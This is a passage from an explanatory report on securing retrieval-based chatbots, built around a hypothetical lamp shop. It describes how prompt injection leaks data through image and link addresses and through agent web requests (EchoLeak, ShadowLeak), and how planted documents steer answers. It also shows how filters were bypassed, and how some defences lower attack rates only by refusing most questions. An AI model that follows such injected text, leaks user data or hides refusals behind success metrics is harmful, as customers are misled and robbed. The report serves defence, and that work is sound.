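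The shop would still have to sort its text carefully. If the staff handbook repeats the public returns policy, the upper limit will flag correct answers about returns, so the shop should remove duplicated passages from the confidential set. It should also use exact matching to search for discount codes and passwords, because they are too short to affect a similarity score much. Xie and colleagues advise keeping highly confidential material, such as trade secrets, out of RAG systems.

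Separate sets suit a public chatbot better than Copilot. The lamp shop can treat all its customers alike, but an employee may be allowed to read a file that a colleague can't. An upper limit on internal text would also block Copilot's normal answers. Companies can instead restrict what Copilot retrieves. Microsoft lets them label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them, and Aim Labs notes that they can also stop it from using external emails. These settings work before the model writes anything, so they don't depend on recognising stolen text in a response.

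### Rules for links and images

When a chat window displays an image, the user's browser requests it from the address in the response. If the model has put private data in that address, the request sends the data to whoever runs the server. A link does the same if the user clicks it.

Similarity is a poor way to stop this. "Read our returns policy at lampshop.example" and "Read our returns policy at lampshop-help.example" would have very similar embeddings, but a different person could own each site. The operator needs a rule that compares addresses exactly, such as an allowed list:

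1. After the model finishes, ordinary code finds every link and image in the response, in every format that the chat window can display.
2. It extracts the site name from each address and looks for an exact match on a short list of approved sites.
3. It removes any link or image that isn't on the list before the chat window displays the response.
4. As a second layer, the operator sets a content security policy, which tells the browser which sites it may load images and other content from.

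This rule would remove the phishing link from the lamp shop chatbot's answer regardless of the sentence's score. The code should also delete unapproved web addresses written as plain text, because a customer could type one into a browser.

In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. A similarity check is probabilistic, while an allowed list can be deterministic. Microsoft says it has blocked data theft through images and certain untrusted links this way.

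The guarantee holds only if the list and the code are sound. Copilot already had a link filter and a content security policy, and EchoLeak got past both. One weakness was that an approved service would fetch content from other sites on request, so it could pass data to a site that wasn't approved. The lamp shop should leave such services off its list. For images, it could also let the model choose only a product number and have ordinary code supply the address, so that the model couldn't hide data in the address.

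The simplest rule is to display no links. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon fixed a similar flaw in its Q assistant for businesses this way. The rule would be inconvenient for a shop whose customers need links to their order pages.

Display rules also can't stop requests that the assistant makes from its own servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. A hidden instruction in an email could make the research agent visit a web address containing data from the user's inbox. The request came from the service, so it might never appear in the user's browser. An operator whose chatbot can open web pages therefore needs to restrict those requests too, though even restrictions built for this purpose can have gaps. Willison reports in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*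 that in 2026 a researcher found a flaw in Claude's tool for fetching web pages, which its developers had designed to prevent this kind of theft.

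## Poisoned knowledge bases: when the reference agrees with the attacker

Like an allowed list of links, a trusted reference set protects customers only while the operator controls what goes into it. If an attacker's text gets into the set, the check can approve a false answer and block a correct one, because it measures only whether the set supports a response. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of methods for detecting hallucinations, distinguishes support from truth, since a statement can be true but unsupported by the chosen sources, or supported by them but false.

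### Approving the false answer, blocking the correct one

The lamp shop's similarity score uses each sentence's best match, so adding an article can raise scores but not lower them. The scammer's article, for example, raised the phishing sentence's score from 0.46 to 0.93. To make the check block correct answers, an attacker has to overwrite or delete a genuine passage. Suppose the scammer steals an employee's login and replaces the passage on refund times with a request for a card number. The sentence "We refund your card within five working days of receiving the parcel" then loses its best match. Unless the new text closely resembles that sentence, its score falls from 0.84 to 0.50, the score of its next-best match, and the check blocks a correct response.

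With an entailment classifier, adding an article is enough, because under the rule described earlier, a single contradicting passage blocks a sentence. Suppose a planted article gives the return period as 14 days and the classifier makes no mistakes:

| Reference set | "Within 30 days" (true) | "Within 14 days" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine policy only | Pass | Block |
| Genuine policy and planted article | Block | Block |
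| Planted article in place of the policy | Block | Pass |

In the middle row, each answer has one passage that supports it and one that contradicts it, so the chatbot can no longer answer questions about the return period. If the shop relaxed the rule to pass any sentence with one supporting passage, both answers would get through.

Standard evaluation tools won't reveal the problem. Giri and colleagues point out that RAGAS and a similar tool, ARES, measure how faithful an answer is to the retrieved text but don't check whether anyone has tampered with that text.

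### Five defences against one planted document

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) measured how often a single planted document changes an answer. They took 100 questions from each of three public datasets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and kept only questions that the system answered correctly from clean documents. For each question, they planted one document of at most 100 words that supported a wrong answer, and the system retrieved five passages. They tested their own attack, DenialRAG, and four older ones. They counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response.

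Without a defence, attack success rates on eight models ranged from 25% to 99%. Adding clean passages did little to reduce the planted one's effect. When DenialRAG's document was the only passage in the prompt, the attack succeeded 87% of the time on Mistral 7B and 86% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 19 clean passages beside it, the rates were 93% and 83%. A model that reads all its passages together evidently doesn't just give the answer that most of them support.

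They then ran five published defences on six of the models. The percentages below average their results over the models and datasets:

| Defence | What it does | DenialRAG | PIA-direct | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76% | 74% | 69% |
| Query paraphrasing | Rewords the question before retrieval | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| TrustRAG | Drops passages that conflict with other passages or with the model's own knowledge | 44% | 64% | 53% |
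| InstructRAG | Tells the model to be sceptical of the passages | 47% | 30% | 38% |
| AstuteRAG | Has the model reconcile the passages with what it already knows | 47% | 26% | 37% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from separate groups of passages, then takes a vote | 18% | 19% | 19% |

PIA-direct, one of the older attacks, injects instructions, so its column is the closest to indirect prompt injection. None of the five defences checks response similarity or uses a separate vetted reference set.

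The averages hide large differences between models. AstuteRAG cut the attack success rate on GPT-5.2 from 73% to 8%, but it left GPT-5-mini at 58% and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4 (43%, compared with 46%). InstructRAG brought GPT-5.2 down to 20% but Mistral 7B only from 74% to 70%. An operator who changes models would have to test the defence again.

AstuteRAG and TrustRAG also rely on the model's own knowledge, which would probably help the lamp shop less. The test questions concern public facts, such as the number of episodes in a television series. A large model may have learned those answers in training, but it is unlikely to have learned a small shop's return period. Even what it learned about public facts goes out of date. DenialRAG's average success rate fell from 83.5% on four cheaper models to 53.2% on four frontier ones, but the rate for an attack that presents its false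 answer as a recent update fell only from 76.5% to 64.7%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can't easily detect from its training alone whether a fact has since changed, and prices and policies are facts that can change.

RobustRAG did best, and its true attack success rate could be lower than 19%. Its average rate for each of the five attacks was between 18% and 20%, while the same attacks ranged from 53% to 76% without a defence. If the planted documents caused all the remaining successes, the stronger attacks should have had more of them. Some may come from the scoring, which counts a response as a success even if it mentions the wrong answer only to reject it. HotpotQA, where RobustRAG had its highest rate (30%), also includes yes-or-no questions, and a search for "no" would match "I don't know". Running each defence with no planted document would show how often this happens,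 but the paper doesn't report such a test.

The attacks were not adapted to the defences either. Xu, Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of RAG security that few defences face attackers who know about them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks to each, with success rates above 90% for most.

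### When a low attack rate comes from refusals

A defence that refuses to answer can lower the attack success rate without recognising any attacks. Zhurekbay and colleagues don't report refusals, but Yingyan He does in a master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026). The thesis tests a system that answers questions about UK building regulations, such as how wide an escape stair must be. The system runs on LightRAG, an open-source framework that retrieves passages and builds a graph of the people, things and rules they mention. With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of 150 questions.

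One of the defences in the thesis is close to a response check. An entailment classifier compares the answer with the evidence it cites, and the system withholds any answer that the classifier can't confirm. Every configuration that included this check refused 69–80% of the questions under attack, and accuracy on clean documents fell by up to 74 percentage points. In the main experiment, the classifier never labelled an answer as contradicted by the evidence. It rejected answers only because the evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted them, so the check stopped the attacks by being hard to satisfy. It also compared answers with the cited evidence, which could itself be poisoned, rather than with a separate vetted set.

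Some scoring rules count refusals as successful defences. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), which describes a defence against poisoned documents, the judge treats "I don't know" as a rejection of the attacker's claim. By that rule, a chatbot that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero. The lamp shop should therefore record refusals and correct answers as well as successful attacks.

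The thesis also found that users couldn't rely on tone to spot a poisoned answer. Under attack, the system's accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, while the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3.

### A verifier that reads the documents

An operator could instead check the documents for poison before the model answers. *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included such a filter in a test of agents that collect facts from several documents in turn. A typical question asks for the country of the stock exchange where a company lists its shares. The filter, called a groundedness verifier, uses GPT-5.1 to rate each retrieved document from 0 to 3 for severity and drops those that score 2 or more.

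The defence had no measurable effect, with attacks succeeding 83.3% of the time without it and 83.0% with it. The test used 144 questions, so the gap is about half an attack, and 83.0% is probably an average over several runs. An attack counted as successful if the agent read an edited document and then looked up the wrong thing. Without a defence, the final answer changed 63.2% of the time.

Every statement in the edited documents was true, but the attacker had changed the presentation to draw the agent's attention to the wrong name. The filter had nothing false to find, so the result is not evidence about planted false facts.

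A response check that tests each claim separately could miss the same kind of error. Suppose the lamp shop allows returns within 14 days for lamps bought in a sale and within 30 days for all others. If an attacker got the chatbot to tell a customer who paid full price that "the return period is 14 days", a genuine passage would appear to support the claim. The check would also need the customer's question and order details to detect the mistake.

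In the same study, running the agent three times and taking the majority result left an attack success rate of 75.7%, because all three runs read the same edited documents.

### Counting the sources that agree

A vote is more useful if each answer comes from a different passage. Suppose the lamp shop retrieves five passages about the return period. Following RobustRAG's approach, the program has the model answer from each passage separately and keeps the most common answer:

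| Poisoned passages | Answers of "30 days" | Answers of "14 days" | Winning answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4 | 1 | 30 days |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 | 14 days |

One poisoned passage isn't enough to change the result of the vote, but with three, the false answer wins. A check that used the winning answer as its reference would then pass the false answer, "14 days", and flag the correct one, "30 days".

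Requiring four matching answers out of five would make it harder to get the false answer approved, because the attacker would need four poisoned passages. But two would be enough to block the correct answer. The attacker also needs fewer passages if some of the genuine ones don't mention the return period. If only two of the five passages mention it and one of those is planted, the vote is tied.

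RobustRAG can prove that its answers to some questions will stay correct whatever the attacker writes, as long as the number of poisoned passages stays within a set limit. The proof works only if the honest evidence outweighs the malicious evidence. According to Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 69–71% of questions in a multiple-choice dataset had a provably correct answer, but only 31–38% did when the same kind of question came without choices. They warn that defences based on agreement often assume that attackers control only a minority of the passages.

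Whether this assumption holds depends on how attackers get in. If each passage had an independent 10% chance of being poisoned, three or more of the five would be poisoned less than 1% of the time. But a scammer who can post one community article can usually post three. The shop could count one vote per author instead of one per passage, though a scammer could get around this by opening several accounts.

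Agreement is also the wrong test for the shop's own policies. The shop alone decides its return period, so community articles can only repeat it or misstate it. If the period is 30 days, a hundred articles that give it as 14 don't change it. Votes work better for facts that different people have checked for themselves, such as whether a lamp works with a particular dimmer switch.

### Keeping the reference set clean

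For policies, the shop needs to control what enters the reference set. It could admit each document like this:

1. A named member of staff proposes the document, and a second person approves it.
2. The reviewer reads the plain text that the software will embed, not the formatted page. White text on a white background becomes visible this way.
3. If the document replaces an older version, the software highlights what has changed, so that the reviewer can't easily overlook a 30 that has become a 14.
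4. A program computes a hash of the approved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and records it in a list called a manifest, with the source, version, date and approver.
5. Before loading a file into the reference set, the software computes the hash again and rejects the file if it doesn't match the manifest.

The publisher of an outside document, such as a manufacturer's manual, can also sign it digitally. The signature lets the shop confirm who issued the file and that nobody has changed it since.

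Yingyan He tested a filter based on a manifest of hashes in a thesis. The filter excluded the poisoned passages with no measurable loss of accuracy on clean documents, though a variant that used the graph differently lost 32 percentage points. Because the filter doesn't judge content, it treats an unregistered genuine amendment exactly like a forged one.

The filter also often failed when the thesis left a genuine amendment out of the manifest. The amendment's wording still reached the model in 14 of 16 cases, because LightRAG had already used the amendment to write descriptions for its graph, without recording which document they came from. Poisoned text reached the model the same way. If the lamp shop's software writes summaries of its documents, each summary needs a label identifying the original, so that staff can remove both. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language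 Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends keeping such records at every stage from ingestion to the final answer, and notes that current vector databases often hold little information about trust.

Signatures and hashes don't help if an authorised person approves a bad document. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier result in which an insider with valid signing credentials returned the attack success rate to its undefended level, despite checks on each document's origin. They therefore require a check of the content too. They also recommend matching the clean-up to the evidence, so the operator should withdraw everything from a publisher whose credentials were stolen, but can withdraw a single batch or version if only that upload looks suspicious. The operator has to keep the list of withdrawn items for as long as any backup exists, because restoring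 a backup without it could bring back the poisoned documents.

The shop should also log which trusted passage supported each sentence that the check approved. If staff later find a poisoned passage, they can identify the affected customers. Two of the defences in Xu, Zhang and colleagues' survey trace in the opposite direction, from bad answers to the passages responsible.

Source tiers let the shop use less trusted documents without trusting every document equally. It could put its own policies in the top tier, manufacturers' manuals in the next, and reviewed community articles at the bottom. A lower tier could add information but never override a higher one, and only the top tier could support a sentence that contains a link or a request for payment details. The 14-day article would no longer block the correct answer, because the shop's policy outranks it.

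Someone still has to assign the tiers. *TrustRAG* (2026), unrelated to the defence of the same name in the table above, has a committee score the credibility of sources and records their origins on a blockchain. It warns that evaluators' scores can leak or invite manipulation if they are collected openly. A shop with a few hundred articles of its own has little need for this, but it might suit several organisations that share a knowledge base and don't fully trust each other.

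### Coverage against trust

The more carefully the shop vets its reference set, the longer new facts take to reach it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues measured this delay in a system that takes in new documents continuously. When the system checked documents before making them available, clean ones took up to 6.3 seconds to appear, compared with 3 milliseconds when it released them immediately. Their compromise is to release new documents immediately but hide any whose check misses a deadline. When the checks fell behind, the deadline cut the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7.

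That may be acceptable for a retrieval corpus. For a reference set, it seems better to check entries before adding them, because a poisoned entry could let a hijacked response through even if it is present only briefly. An automated check adds a delay of a few seconds, which does little harm, but human review takes much longer.

Suppose the lamp shop publishes ten new articles a week, each article supports 40 correct answers a day, and the check flags all of those answers until staff approve the article. If approval takes two days, the check wrongly flags about 114 responses a day. If approval takes a week, it wrongly flags 400 a day, so slow approval alone would produce twice as many flags as the 200 a day that staff in the earlier example could review. The shop could avoid most of these flags by approving each article before the chatbot can retrieve it, but the chatbot would lack the new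 information until then.

Facts that a customer supplies cause a different problem. If a customer writes that a lamp arrived with a cracked shade, a helpful reply will mention the crack, and no trusted passage will support it. The program can check that part of the reply against the customer's message, but it should use the message only for that conversation and never to support a claim about the shop's policies.

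How much of this a deployment can bear depends mainly on who writes the facts it needs and how often they change:

| Deployment | Where the facts come from | Suitability of a small vetted set |
|---|---|---|
| Building regulations or medicine leaflets | Official documents with occasional amendments | Good, if staff admit amendments promptly |
| A shop's returns and refunds | The shop's own policies | Good |
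| Staff assistant that also reads a forum | Policies and colleagues' tips | Good for policy questions, poor for the rest |
| News or web research | New pages by strangers | Poor |
| Summaries of emails or uploaded files | The text that the user supplies | Very poor |

For building regulations, a refusal is inconvenient, but a wrong measurement could make a building unsafe. Yingyan He recommends that answers state the edition and start date of the rule they rely on, and that a person verify any value that affects safety. In He's thesis, fabricated amendment notices appeared in all 18 answers to questions about them, so even a system limited to official documents needs a reliable way to tell which amendments are genuine.

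A summary of an email can only be checked against the email itself, which may contain the injected instruction. Operators of email assistants therefore have to rely on other measures, such as limiting which links the assistant can display and which tools it can use.
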